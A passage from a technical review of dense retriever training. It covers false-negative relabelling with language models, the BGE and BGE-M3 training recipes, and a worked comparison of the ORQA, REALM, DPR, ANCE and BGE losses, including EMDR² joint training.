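A more direct remedy is to have a language model read the mined passages. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* for seven datasets used to train the later BGE models. GPT-4o-mini looked for relevant passages among the hard negatives, and the larger GPT-4o checked its findings. In MS MARCO, 326,301 of 485,823 training questions (67%) had at least one false negative among their hard negatives, which averaged 25 per question. The text of the paper, however, gives a maximum of 56%. In SciDocsRR, a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%.

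They then trained the same retriever, a 110-million-parameter E5 model, on several versions of the data. With the original labels, the average nDCG on 16 BEIR datasets was 0.508. Discarding every question that had a false negative lowered it slightly to 0.506, while removing only the false negatives raised it to 0.511. Relabelling them as additional positives raised it further, to 0.515. Relabelling helped more on the seven test sets unlike anything in the training data, where the average rose from 0.425 to 0.445.

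These gains are small, given that two thirds of the questions in the largest set had a wrong label. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o's judgments are far from perfect. Their agreement with human judges had a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a question about which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is about food, GPT-4o marked a passage on a third magazine, *Food & Wine*, as relevant. In other cases the original label was wrong. For a question about when the leading professional ice hockey league was established, a passage labelled positive gave the founding date of a single team, 1997, while a passage labelled negative gave the correct year, 1917.

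*ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced GPT-4o with the open model Qwen3-32B and made the check more specific. The model copies out the part of each passage that answers the question, or reports that there is none, and then ranks these excerpts. A negative passage becomes a positive if its excerpt ranks above the positive's, and is removed from the training data if its excerpt ranks lower. Only passages with no answer remain negatives. This method scored 0.521 on the same 16 datasets, compared with 0.511 for the 95% rule.

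Choi and colleagues conclude that relabelling and filtering work best together, but the evidence for this is questionable. Their scores for relabelling alone are identical to three decimals, on all 16 datasets, to those Thakur and colleagues had published for removing the false negatives found by GPT-4o-mini. This looks like a copying error.

The size of the checking model had a clearer effect. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the score fell to 0.501, below the score with uncorrected data. Out of ten hard negatives, this model relabeled 3.1 as positives and removed 3.9, leaving only three for training. The 32-billion-parameter model left more than six.

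### Whether mining still pays

As retrievers improve, they rank more of the unlabelled relevant passages near the top, so mining selects more false negatives. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) gives this as one reason to have a language model write negatives instead. But it finds that adding such texts naively often makes retrieval worse. Some are off topic and too easy to reject, and the retriever can learn to recognise others by their style rather than their relevance.

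For a retriever that is already strong, mining may add little. *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026) fine-tuned a BGE model on medical texts, with and without ANCE-style negatives filtered by the 95% rule. Fine-tuning raised the overall score by 0.022, but the mined negatives brought no significant further gain, helping on one task and hurting on another. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026), which covers models that embed images as well as text, found no consistent gain from mining or from filtering alone. The best results came from combining both with batches of similar examples, so that each question also gets hard negatives from the other examples in its batch.

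Mined negatives still helped in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), where training with in-batch negatives alone gave lower scores on most of 14 datasets than training that included mined ones. But the mined negatives also strengthened the retriever's preference for text written by language models over text written by people. This preference was strongest when training used only mined negatives.

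## BGE: large-batch contrastive training for general use

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the BGE models (BAAI General Embeddings) in August 2023 as encoders that people could use on their own texts without further training. ORQA, REALM and DPR all answer factual questions from Wikipedia, but a general-purpose encoder also has to serve web search, find paraphrases and group texts by topic. *C-Pack* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes training the encoder in three stages, first on plain text, then on 100 million pairs of related texts, and finally on 838,465 labelled pairs. The last two stages use DPR's form of loss, but replace its dot products with cosine similarities divided by a temperature.

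The models come in three sizes for Chinese and three for English. The Chinese scores below are for the largest model, which has 326 million parameters and produces vectors of 1,024 numbers.

### Rebuilding a text from one vector

A dense retriever needs a single vector that holds the content of the whole text, but BERT's usual pretraining, which consists of filling in missing words, doesn't force any vector to do this. *RetroMAE* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a pretraining task that does, and BGE uses it as the first stage of training.

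Their example is the sentence "Norwegian forest cat is a breed of domestic cat originating in northern Europe". The encoder receives it with 15% to 30% of the words blanked out and turns it into one vector. A second network, the decoder, receives that vector along with a more heavily damaged copy, in which 50% to 70% of the words are missing. It might get "__ __ cat is __ breed __ __ cat __ in __ __". Grammar is enough to restore "a" and "of", but "Norwegian" and "Europe" have to come from the vector. The loss is

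$$L=L_{\text{enc}}-\sum_{i\in\text{missing}}\log P_{\text{dec}}(x_i\mid h,\tilde X)$$

where h is the vector, X̃ is the decoder's damaged copy, and L_enc is BERT's usual loss on the words missing from the encoder's copy. The task needs no pairs and no negatives.

The encoder has 12 layers, but the decoder has only one, because a more powerful decoder could work out many missing words from the remaining ones and would make little use of the vector. A one-layer decoder also allows a refinement called enhanced decoding, which predicts every word of the text, each from its own random selection of the other words. The basic version learns only from the missing words and uses the same context to predict all of them.

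After fine-tuning on MS MARCO with DPR's method, a RetroMAE encoder reached an MRR@10 of 0.355, compared with 0.317 for BERT. On 18 BEIR datasets it was not trained on, its average nDCG was 0.452, compared with 0.371 for BERT and 0.407 for the best competing pretraining method.

There is less evidence that the decoder has to be weak. Without enhanced decoding, decoders with one, two and three layers scored 0.346, 0.345 and 0.344 on MS MARCO, although even three layers is a small network. Removing only 15% of the decoder's words, also without enhanced decoding, gave 0.344, well above BERT. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using the vector in the reconstruction, with a little more from making the task harder.

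RetroMAE also matters less when plenty of training pairs follow it. When Xiao and colleagues started BGE from an ordinary Chinese language model, without RetroMAE, its retrieval score after the 100 million pairs was 62.6 rather than 63.9. *M3-Embedding* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect in BGE-M3, BGE's multilingual successor. On MIRACL, a search test in 18 languages, the model scored 60.5 after fine-tuning on labelled data alone. Adding RetroMAE before fine-tuning raised the score to 66.1, and adding unlabelled pairs between the two stages raised it to 69.2. The RetroMAE stage used 184 million texts in 105 languages, so some of the 5.6-point gain may come from the extra text.

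### A hundred million pairs from the web

Xiao and colleagues took text pairs from web pages, matching titles with articles, subheadings with the passages below them, and questions with answers from sites such as Zhihu, a large Chinese social network. They collected 200 million English pairs in the same way. No one labelled these pairs, and a headline may have little to do with its article.

To remove bad pairs, Xiao and colleagues scored each one with an existing embedding model, Text2Vec, and dropped those below 0.43. Like DPR's use of BM25 to find positives, this can discard good pairs whose connection the filter fails to detect. Text2Vec was much weaker than the model it helped to train, with a Chinese retrieval score of at most 41.9 against BGE's final 71.5. Xiao and colleagues read samples and concluded that the filter removed unrelated pairs well, but they did not train a model on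 unfiltered pairs for comparison.

### Why cosines need a temperature

The second stage puts cos(q, p)/τ in place of the scores in DPR's loss, where τ is the temperature. All the negatives come from the same batch, so with 19,200 pairs each text has 19,199 of them. For the perfect encoder imagined earlier for DPR, with a cosine of 1 for the positive and −1 for every negative, the loss at a temperature of 1 is still

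$$\log\left(1+19{,}199\,e^{-2}\right)\approx7.9$$

Giving every text the same score would produce a loss of log 19,200, or about 9.9. Ranking perfectly would therefore lower the loss by only about 2. Larger batches raise the lowest possible loss further, since each additional negative adds to the sum.

The table shows the effect of lower temperatures. The third column assumes a more realistic encoder, with a cosine of 0.8 for the positive and 0.3 for every negative. The fourth compares the pushes on two negatives with cosines of 0.7 and 0.6.

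| Temperature | Lowest possible loss | Loss with cosines of 0.8 and 0.3 | Push on the 0.7 negative relative to the 0.6 one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.86 | 9.36 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 4.87 | 2.7 times |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 7.4 times |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 22,000 times |

The last column follows from the gradient. The derivative of the loss with respect to a negative's cosine is that negative's probability divided by τ, so the ratio of two negatives' derivatives is e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the difference between their cosines. At a temperature of 1, a nearly relevant text and an unrelated one receive almost equal gradients, while at 0.01 nearly all of the gradient on the negatives goes to the highest-scoring one.

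A low temperature therefore works a little like ANCE's mining, because it concentrates training on the hardest negatives already in the batch, and it is just as vulnerable to false negatives. Temperature also affects how the vectors spread out. Xiao and colleagues do not state the temperature they used.

### What a bigger batch adds

BGE's second stage uses no mined hard negatives, so any hard negatives in a batch are there by chance. Xiao and colleagues trained with three batch sizes and tested the models on C-MTEB, their collection of 35 Chinese datasets. The retrieval score is nDCG over the top ten results.

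| Batch size | Retrieval | Classification | Clustering | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 57.25 | 65.71 | 49.52 | 56.43 |
| 2,048 | 60.96 | 67.42 | 49.04 | 57.92 |
| 19,200 | 63.90 | 68.59 | 47.73 | 59.00 |

Retrieval gains the most from larger batches. The first increase, by a factor of 8, adds 3.7 points, and the second, by a factor of about 9, adds 2.9, so the benefit shrinks only slowly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that retrieval benefits because it has to pick out one text from a very large number.

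Clustering gets slightly worse. One possible reason is that a larger batch contains more pairs of articles on the same subject. Clustering should put two articles about the same football club close together, but the loss treats each as a negative for the other's title.

The retrieval gain may come from the extra negatives or from steadier updates, which were mostly responsible for the gain in DPR. Xiao and colleagues do not separate these two effects or say whether the three models processed the same total number of pairs.

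BGE's training fits batches of 19,200 pairs into memory by sharing vectors between GPUs and recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. For BGE-M3, which accepts texts of up to 8,192 word pieces, Chen and colleagues put texts of similar length in the same batch, so that short ones need little padding, and encoded long ones in smaller groups. This allowed batches of 67,200 pairs for texts under 500 word pieces and 9,984 for the longest.

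### Labels, instructions and one hard negative

The third stage has less than 1% as many pairs as the second, but people labelled most of them. The pairs come from search, question answering and sentence comparison datasets. Xiao and colleagues also gave each pair one hard negative, mined from the task's own collection using ANCE's method.

Different tasks can require different neighbours for the same text. For "How do I renew my passport?", a search engine should return a page with the steps, while a tool for finding duplicate questions should return "What is the process for getting a new passport?" One question vector can't be closest to both. BGE adds a short instruction to the question, such as "search relevant passages for the query", so the same question can have a different vector for each task. It adds no instruction to the passages, so developers can keep one index for several tasks.

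| Chinese model | Retrieval | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 52.00 | 53.02 |
| Multilingual E5, large | 63.66 | 58.84 |
| BGE after the web pairs | 63.90 | 59.00 |
| BGE after labelled pairs, without instructions | 70.55 | 63.40 |
| BGE after labelled pairs, with instructions | 71.53 | 63.96 |

BGE matches E5 after training on the web pairs alone and far outscores it after the labelled stage. Instructions account for about one of the 7.6 points that the labelled stage adds to retrieval, but they seem to hurt clustering, which scored 50.0 without them and 48.4 with them. The remaining 6.6 points come from the labels and the hard negatives, and no experiment separates their effects. The benchmark shares some sources with the labelled training data, including DuReader and T²-Ranking, so part of the gain probably comes from training on similar questions.

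In 2023, the largest English BGE model averaged 64.2 on the 56 datasets of MTEB, 1.1 points above the previous best. It scored 54.3 on retrieval, compared with 52.2 for its closest rival, GTE.

### BGE-M3: three scores from one encoder

BGE-M3 adds word matching to dense retrieval, which should help with rare names such as Thoros of Myr. A single run of its encoder produces the dense and word-matching scores, as well as a multi-vector score.

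The dense score is the usual cosine of the question's vector and the passage's. For the second score, the model gives each word piece t a weight, w, according to its importance in the text, and adds up the products for the pieces that question and passage share:

$$s_{\text{lex}}=\sum_{t\in q\cap p}w_{q,t}\,w_{p,t}$$

These weights depend on context, unlike BM25's, so the model can learn that "Thoros" matters more than "plays" in that question. Chen and colleagues call this the sparse score because most words in the vocabulary have a weight of zero in any one text.

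The multi-vector score keeps a vector for every word piece. For each of the question's N pieces it finds the most similar piece of the passage, then averages the results:

$$s_{\text{mul}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;E_q[i]\cdot E_p[j]$$

Here E_q[i] and E_p[j] are the vectors of piece i of the question and piece j of the passage. With this score, "villain" can match "bad guy" without one vector having to summarise the whole passage. However, a passage of 150 pieces needs 150 vectors, so Chen and colleagues used the score only to reorder the dense retriever's top 200 results.

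Each score makes different mistakes, so a weighted sum of them should be more reliable than any one alone. BGE-M3 uses this sum to teach all three:

$$s_{\text{inter}}=s_{\text{dense}}+0.3\,s_{\text{lex}}+s_{\text{mul}}$$

A softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities T_j for the candidate passages. Another softmax does the same for each individual score, which gives P_j. The extra loss for each score is the cross-entropy

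$$L'=-\sum_jT_j\log P_j,\qquad\frac{\partial L'}{\partial s_j}=P_j-T_j$$

where the derivative treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed and leaves out the temperature. This is knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another. Chen and colleagues call their version self-knowledge distillation because the teacher is made of the model's own scores.

DPR's loss is the special case in which the teacher gives the labelled passage a probability of 1 and every other passage 0. The table compares the two losses on the Thoros question, using made-up probabilities for the dense and combined scores.

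| Passage | Dense probability | Combined probability | Push from the label | Push from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled passage naming the actor | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.70 | +0.20 |
| Unlabelled passage naming the actor | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Biography of Pål Sverre Hagen | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

The label-based loss lowers the second passage's score, although the passage answers the question. Distillation raises it, because the combined score for that passage is high, and still lowers the biography's score almost as strongly as the label-based loss does. If the combined score is wrong about a passage, distillation passes the error on, which is a good reason to keep the labels too. BGE-M3 gives the two losses equal weight.

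Chen and colleagues trained the model with and without distillation and measured nDCG on MIRACL.

| Score used for search | With distillation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 69.2 | 68.7 |
| Word weights | 53.9 | 36.7 |
| Multi-vector | 70.5 | 69.3 |

Distillation raises the word-weight score by 17.2 points and the dense score by only half a point. This is roughly what one would expect if the weakest scoring method has the most to learn from the combined scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense and word-based training interfere with each other and that distillation largely corrects this. Searching with all three scores brings the result to 71.5.

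BM25 scores 31.9 in the BGE-M3 paper's main comparison, but that version splits text with BGE-M3's tokenizer. With standard text processing, BM25 reaches 38.5, so the word weights would have scored below it without distillation. On long documents in 13 languages, BM25 with standard processing scores 64.1, compared with 62.2 for the word weights and 52.5 for the dense score. Combining all three BGE-M3 scores gives 65.0. Word weights are least useful when the question and the passages are in different languages and share few words. With English passages and questions in 25 other languages or regional variants, they placed an answer in the top 100 for 45.3% of questions, compared with 75.1% for the dense score.

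### Learning from a larger model

Most recent recipes distil from a separate, larger model. IBM's *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) follows BGE's outline for an English encoder of 149 million parameters. It starts with RetroMAE and adds a version for tables, where many of the missing words would be numbers that no context could restore. The decoder rebuilds a written summary of the table instead. Contrastive training on loosely related pairs comes next, with a longer denominator than DPR's:

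$$Z=e^{s(q,p^+)}+\alpha\sum_{p^-}e^{s(q,p^-)}+\beta\sum_{q'}e^{s(q,q')}+\gamma\sum_{p^-}e^{s(p^+,p^-)}$$

This is DPR's loss when α = 1 and β = γ = 0. The β term pushes the question away from other questions in the batch, and the γ term pushes the right passage away from the wrong ones.

The final general stage replaces BGE's fine-tuning on labels with distillation. A 7-billion-parameter teacher built from the language model Mistral scores each question's positive and its mined hard negatives, and the small encoder learns to match the resulting probabilities. The IBM team found that this improved the model more than fine-tuning on hard negatives did.

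The finished model scores 56.4 on ordinary English retrieval, slightly above the 54.8 of the base size of BGE v1.5, a revision of the 2023 model. Its lead is much larger on a set of long-document tests (67.8 against 33.9) and on finding passages during a conversation (57.6 against 38.8), tasks that BGE's 2023 training did not target.

IBM's *Granite Embedding Multilingual R2 Models* (2026) reports a 311-million-parameter encoder's scores after each training stage. The training recipe lists no RetroMAE step. The team trained the starting encoder briefly on MIRACL data to get a score for it.

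| Training so far | Multilingual retrieval | MIRACL | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting encoder | 45.0 | 43.5 | 36.4 |
| Contrastive training added | 55.8 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Distillation added | 61.2 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Longer texts added | 63.7 | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| Merging with an English model added | 65.2 | 59.8 | 63.9 |

IBM's distillation stage adds 5 to 10 points, but it also introduces mined hard negatives and more training. *Giga-Embeddings* isolates the teacher's contribution by training a 480-million-parameter model with and without distillation under matched conditions. Distillation added 0.09 points in English, 0.12 in Russian and 0.22 on code, differences so small that they could easily be due to chance. IBM's larger gain may therefore come more from the new negatives and additional training than from the teacher's probabilities, though the two projects used different models and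 data.

### The leading models in 2026

It is now common to follow contrastive training with distillation or to combine the two. Jina AI's 677-million-parameter *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) combines task-specific contrastive losses with distillation from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) adapts the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to Persian with contrastive training on over a million pairs, then distils from a teacher. *OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) does much the same for models that embed both images and text, using 51 million pairs from 122 datasets.

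The strongest models have several billion parameters and start from generative language models rather than BERT. Oldridge (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank*, reports that NVIDIA's family of embedding models led the retrieval benchmark RTEB on November 30, 2026. The family includes models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, and NVIDIA used pruning and distillation to make the compact ones. An earlier NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters had ranked first among open models on the multilingual benchmark MMTEB, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B Model Tops the Multilingual Text Retrieval Leaderboard*.

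*MMTEB* extends MTEB to more than 500 tasks in over 1,000 languages. Jina AI's small model scores 67.7 on MMTEB. The 8-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 scores 75.5 on MMTEB and 78.5 on RTEB, according to DoNews' *英伟达开源Nemotron-3-Embed系列嵌入模型* (2026), an automatically generated news brief. It is hard to tell how much of such a lead comes from the loss, because the leading models are far larger than BGE and, as Xie points out, industry laboratories withhold some of their training data, recipes and code even when they release a model's weights.

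A high rank also doesn't guarantee good retrieval in a particular language. In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), the 1-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 did worse than BM25 on specialist Greek texts. Fine-tuning with the same contrastive loss that DPR used put it ahead of both BM25 and an 8-billion-parameter model without Greek training. Its score also rose from 0.165 to 0.564 on 300,000 Greek Wikipedia passages outside its training data. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still scored 0.055 higher on those passages without any adaptation.

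BGE-M3 remains in use as a smaller alternative. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) lists it among the multilingual options with 100 to 600 million parameters, but recommends the larger models to anyone whose hardware can run them fast enough. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) also tests it, alongside the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Nemotron models.

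## The five losses compared on one example

The table lists the main training choices behind the five retrievers. Where a system went through several stages, the cells give them in order.

| | ORQA | REALM | DPR | ANCE | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Supervision | Sentences and their contexts (ICT), then questions with answers | ICT, then hidden names and dates, then questions with answers | Questions with labelled passages | Questions with labelled passages | Plain text, then web pairs, then labelled pairs |
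| Loss | Contrastive, then marginal likelihood | Contrastive, then marginal likelihood | Contrastive | Contrastive | Reconstruction, then contrastive |
| Negatives | In-batch during ICT, then whatever the retriever returns | In-batch during ICT, then whatever the retriever returns | In-batch, plus one from BM25 | One from the retriever's own top 200 | In-batch, later with one mined passage added |
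| Encoders updated | Both during ICT, then only the question encoder | Both during pretraining, then only the question encoder | Both throughout | One shared encoder throughout | One shared encoder throughout |
| Similarity | Dot product | Dot product | Dot product | Dot product | Cosine, temperature 0.01 |
| Numbers per vector | 128 | Probably 128 | 768 | 768 | 384 to 1,024 |

Guu and colleagues don't say how many dimensions REALM's vectors have, but they reused ORQA's fine-tuning settings, so the number is probably 128. The BGE sample code on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, uses one model for both questions and passages and scales every vector to length 1. The temperature comes from the Hugging Face page for *bge base en*.

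### One question, three passages

The Alabama question from the section on ORQA shows how the losses differ. It asks how many districts the state has, and the answer is "seven". Passage A states that Alabama has seven congressional districts. Passage B contains the answer by accident, because it describes Alabama as one of seven states that tax food at the same rate as other goods. Passage C, invented for this comparison, describes how Alabama draws its district boundaries but not how many districts it has.

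Suppose passages A, B and C are the only candidates, with retrieval probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The reader gives "seven" a probability of 0.9 with passage A, 0.5 with B and 0.05 with C. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.48. The table applies the update rules from the earlier sections. Each number shows how strongly a loss pushes a passage's score up or down.

| Passage | Contrastive loss, A labelled | REALM's rule | ORQA's early loss |
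|---|---|---|---|
| A, the right passage | +0.600 | +0.350 | +0.267 |
| B, "seven" by accident | −0.200 | +0.008 | +0.133 |
| C, on topic without the answer | −0.400 | −0.358 | −0.400 |

All three rules raise A and lower C by similar amounts, but their effects on B differ. The contrastive loss lowers B because B isn't the labelled passage. REALM's rule leaves B almost unchanged because the reader does about as well with B as with the average candidate. ORQA's early loss checks only for the answer string, so it counts B as correct and raises it half as much as A.

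The rules look less opposed when we compare the differences between scores, which determine the ranking. The contrastive loss widens the gap between A and B by 0.80, REALM's rule by 0.34 and ORQA's early loss by 0.13. The early loss favours A over B in this example only because A started with twice the probability.

The losses also differ in which probabilities minimize them. If training continued on this one question with the reader held fixed, the contrastive loss would reach zero only when A had all the probability. REALM's loss would also be lowest there, at −log 0.9, or about 0.11. ORQA's early loss would be zero whenever C had no probability, even if B had all of it.

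### How much depends on the reader

Under REALM's rule, the push on B is positive only if the reader's probability for "seven" is higher with B than its average with A and C, which is 0.475. B's probability of 0.5 is slightly above that. A better reader might give "seven" a probability of 0.2 with B, because the sentence is about food tax. The push on B would then be −0.105, and the push on A would rise to +0.457. With a perfect reader, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C, REALM's rule produces the contrastive pushes of +0.6, −0.2 and −0.4.

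B also loses its small advantage as the retriever improves. If training raises A's retrieval probability to 0.6 and lowers C's to 0.2, the average rises to 0.65. The reader's value for B is still 0.5, which is now below the average, so B's push becomes −0.046. REALM's rule can therefore push an accidental match up early in training and down later, whereas ORQA's early loss never pushes it down.

But REALM would not apply its rule to this question, because in pretraining it hides names and dates, and "seven" is neither. When Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM on questions, they used ORQA's approach, so B would have counted as correct in the early loss there too. ORQA's full loss also depends on the reader's scores. It has the same formula as REALM's rule, except that each passage's retrieval probability is replaced with its share of the total probability after the reader has scored the possible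 answers. The middle column of the table therefore describes one part of ORQA's training on questions better than it describes REALM's pretraining on this fact.

### Which passages the contrastive systems would meet

The contrastive column is calculated with A, B and C in the same softmax, but in DPR they usually would not appear together. Karpukhin and colleagues excluded BM25 negatives that contain the answer string, so C could be a negative for this question, but B could not. With just A and C in the softmax, each has a probability of 0.5, so A gets a push of +0.5, C gets −0.5, and B gets no push.

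B could still enter the loss through another question in the batch, as that question's positive or its BM25 negative. Suppose B is the positive for only one other training question. With 128 of the 58,880 questions in a batch, the two questions would share a batch about once in 460 passes through the data. DPR trains for at most 40 passes on Natural Questions, so it would probably never lower B's score for this question. In practice, it changes B's score about as little as REALM's rule does in the example, though for an unrelated reason.

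If no passage were labelled, DPR would take its positive from a BM25 search. BM25 would probably rank A above B, since A contains the word "districts", but the positive could be B. In that case, the filter on answer strings would keep A out of the BM25 negatives, and the loss would compare B only with C. B would get a push of +0.67 and C a push of −0.67. This is worse than ORQA's early loss, because A would get no push.

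ANCE can use either B or C as its negative, because Xiong and colleagues describe no check for the answer string. Each has about a 1 in 200 chance of being drawn. If B is drawn, it competes only with A, and the pushes are +0.33 on A and −0.33 on B. If C is drawn, they are +0.5 on A and −0.5 on C. ANCE is therefore the first of the five systems with a regular way to learn that this accidental match is wrong.

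Either passage could also appear in BGE's training, by chance within a batch or as the hard negative that Xiao and colleagues mine for each labelled pair. BGE differs in the scale of its scores. In the other four systems, a passage with twice the retrieval probability of another has a dot product higher by log 2, or 0.69. With BGE's temperature of 0.01, the same ratio corresponds to a difference in cosine of 0.007. The derivatives with respect to the cosines are also 100 times as large, so the pushes of +0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 become +60, −20 and −40. BGE doesn't necessarily learn 100 times as fast, because the learning rate and the optimiser also affect the size of each step.

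### Two families with much in common

Researchers often divide retrievers into those trained end to end, through the reader's success, and those trained contrastively, on labelled passages. *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever* (Sachan, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) similarly places REALM and Lewis and colleagues' RAG under end-to-end training, and DPR under "disjoint" training, which trains the retriever before the reader.

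ORQA and REALM both start with ICT, whose loss is contrastive, so the division between contrastive and end-to-end training is not sharp. ORQA's passage encoder stays fixed after ICT, so its passage vectors come entirely from contrastive training, and only its question vectors reflect any end-to-end training. REALM fits the end-to-end label better because its pretraining updates both encoders through the reader.

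The losses themselves have a common form. In each case, the push on passage z is

$$T(z)-P(z)$$

where P(z) is the passage's current probability and T(z) is a target. Guu and colleagues' derivation gives REALM's target as the probability of the passage once the answer is known:

$$T(z)=p(z\mid x,y)=\frac{p(y\mid z,x)\,p(z\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with the retrieval probability as the prior and the reader's probability as the likelihood. The targets for the Alabama question are as follows.

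| Source of the target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| REALM's reader and retriever | 0.750 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| Answer string and retriever, in ORQA's early loss | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Subtracting the retrieval probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 from each target gives the pushes in the earlier table. The label's target stays the same throughout training. The other two targets depend on the retriever's own probabilities, so they change with every step and a bad starting point can reinforce itself.

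Several contrastive systems have moved towards using targets produced by a model, such as the reader's check in DistDR, the cross-encoder in RocketQA and the combined scores in BGE-M3. The division between contrastive and other systems doesn't determine where the candidates come from either. ANCE uses DPR's loss but searches the whole collection for candidates, as REALM does. Revela learns from a language model's predictions but takes its candidates from the batch.

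Three decisions are largely separate: where the target comes from, which candidates to use, and which encoders training updates. The names of the two families describe only some of these decisions, so they are a weak basis for predicting, for example, whether a passage planted to fool one retriever will also fool another.

### DPR's test of joint training

Karpukhin and colleagues compared training the retriever and reader separately with training them jointly. The main text of their paper reports an exact match of 41.5% on Natural Questions for the separately trained system and 39.8% for a comparable jointly trained one.

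The 41.5% is a score on the test set, but according to the paper's appendix, the jointly trained system's 39.8% is a score on the development set. The separately trained system also scored 39.8% on the development set.

The experiment also tests a limited kind of joint training, because it started from an already trained DPR model and kept the passage encoder fixed. The system retrieved 100 passages for each of the 16 questions in a batch, and the loss for each question used all 1,600 passages, an idea borrowed from in-batch negatives in contrastive training. The reader still trained on 24 passages per question, drawn from the five highest-ranked positives and the 30 highest-ranked negatives.

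The comparison suggests that further adjusting a trained DPR's question vectors helps little. It does not cover joint training that starts without labelled passages or updates both encoders.

REALM beat DPR on two small datasets when DPR was trained on each one alone. On WebQuestions, which has 3,417 training questions, REALM's exact match was 40.7% and DPR's was 34.6%. On CuratedTREC, which has 1,353, the scores were 46.8% and 25.9%. DPR overtook REALM on both, with 42.4% and 49.4%, once Karpukhin and colleagues trained the retriever on four datasets together and started from a reader trained on Natural Questions. Learning from ordinary text thus helped most when training questions were scarce, and questions from other datasets could make up for the lack of it.

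### RAG and the reader that combines passages

Lewis and colleagues' 2020 RAG system uses both kinds of training in sequence. It starts with DPR's encoders, then trains on the answer's total probability. This second stage updates only the question encoder and the model that writes the answer, so the passage vectors are still DPR's.

The better of RAG's two versions scored 44.5% on the Natural Questions test set, three points above DPR. This gain may not come from joint training, because RAG also has a different and larger reader. RAG has 626 million parameters, compared with 330 million for the DPR system.

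An experiment by Sachan and colleagues suggests how much the reader alone can affect the score. They combined DPR's retriever, without further training, with a Fusion-in-Decoder reader. It encodes each passage separately with the question, then uses all the encoded passages together to write the answer. The combination has 440 million parameters, fewer than RAG, and scored 48.3% with 50 passages and 38.4% with one.

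REALM's training rule does not directly fit Fusion-in-Decoder, because the rule averages over single passages and Fusion-in-Decoder answers from a set of them. An exact version would have to sum over every possible set of 50 passages from a collection of 21 million.

### EMDR²: joint training with many passages

Sachan and colleagues' method, EMDR², avoids this sum by using separate terms for the reader and the retriever. Training maximises

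$$\log p(a\mid q,Z)+\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{SG}\big(p(a\mid q,z_k)\big)\,p(z_k\mid q,Z)$$

where a is the answer, q the question, and Z the set of the K highest-ranked passages, with K usually 50. The first term trains the reader on all the passages together, just as it will use them later. The second trains the retriever. For this term, the same reader estimates the probability of the answer from each passage by itself, and the retriever learns to favour the passages that make the answer likely.

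SG stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the reader's probabilities in the second term as fixed numbers. Otherwise the reader would also learn to answer from single passages, which it doesn't do in use. Stopping the gradient also saves memory and computation.

The second term gives the retriever the same pushes as REALM's rule. For the Alabama question they would again be +0.350, +0.008 and −0.358, but this time in a system that actually trains on questions this way. If an answer requires two passages together, neither may make it likely alone, so the estimate gives the retriever little credit for finding them.

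Sachan and colleagues trained first on ICT for 100,000 steps, then on sentences with hidden names for 82,000 steps, and then on questions. They updated both encoders, rebuilt the index every 500 steps, and used 16 A100 GPUs. The table gives exact match on three test sets. All four systems have the same type of reader and use 50 passages.

| Training of the retriever | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
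|---|---|---|---|
| ICT and hidden names | 40.1% | 59.8% | 40.2% |
| DPR | 48.3% | 66.3% | 45.2% |
| ICT and hidden names, then DPR | 50.4% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| ICT and hidden names, then EMDR² | 52.5% | 71.4% | 48.7% |

EMDR² is trained without labelled passages, yet it beats the best separately trained system by about two points on each set. This result supports joint training more strongly than DPR's experiment counts against it, because the systems have similar readers and the joint version updates both encoders. The scores are from 2021, but Cao and colleagues scored no higher in 2025, when they reached 52% on Natural Questions.

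### What the starting point contributes

Sachan and colleagues also started EMDR² from different retrievers. On the Natural Questions development set, the retriever trained on ICT and hidden names had a top-50 accuracy of 66.4%, while DPR's was 82.3%. After joint training, both reached 86.3%, as did a third retriever that had been through all of these stages and started at 84.5%. Such close agreement is surprising for separate training runs, but the finished systems' exact-match scores were also within half a point of one another.

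On these datasets, labelled passages gave the retriever a better starting point, but joint training made them unnecessary. The experiment does not show that contrastive training is unnecessary, because Sachan and colleagues did not start from plain BERT. Each retriever had already been trained with ICT, DPR's method or both, and both methods use a contrastive loss.

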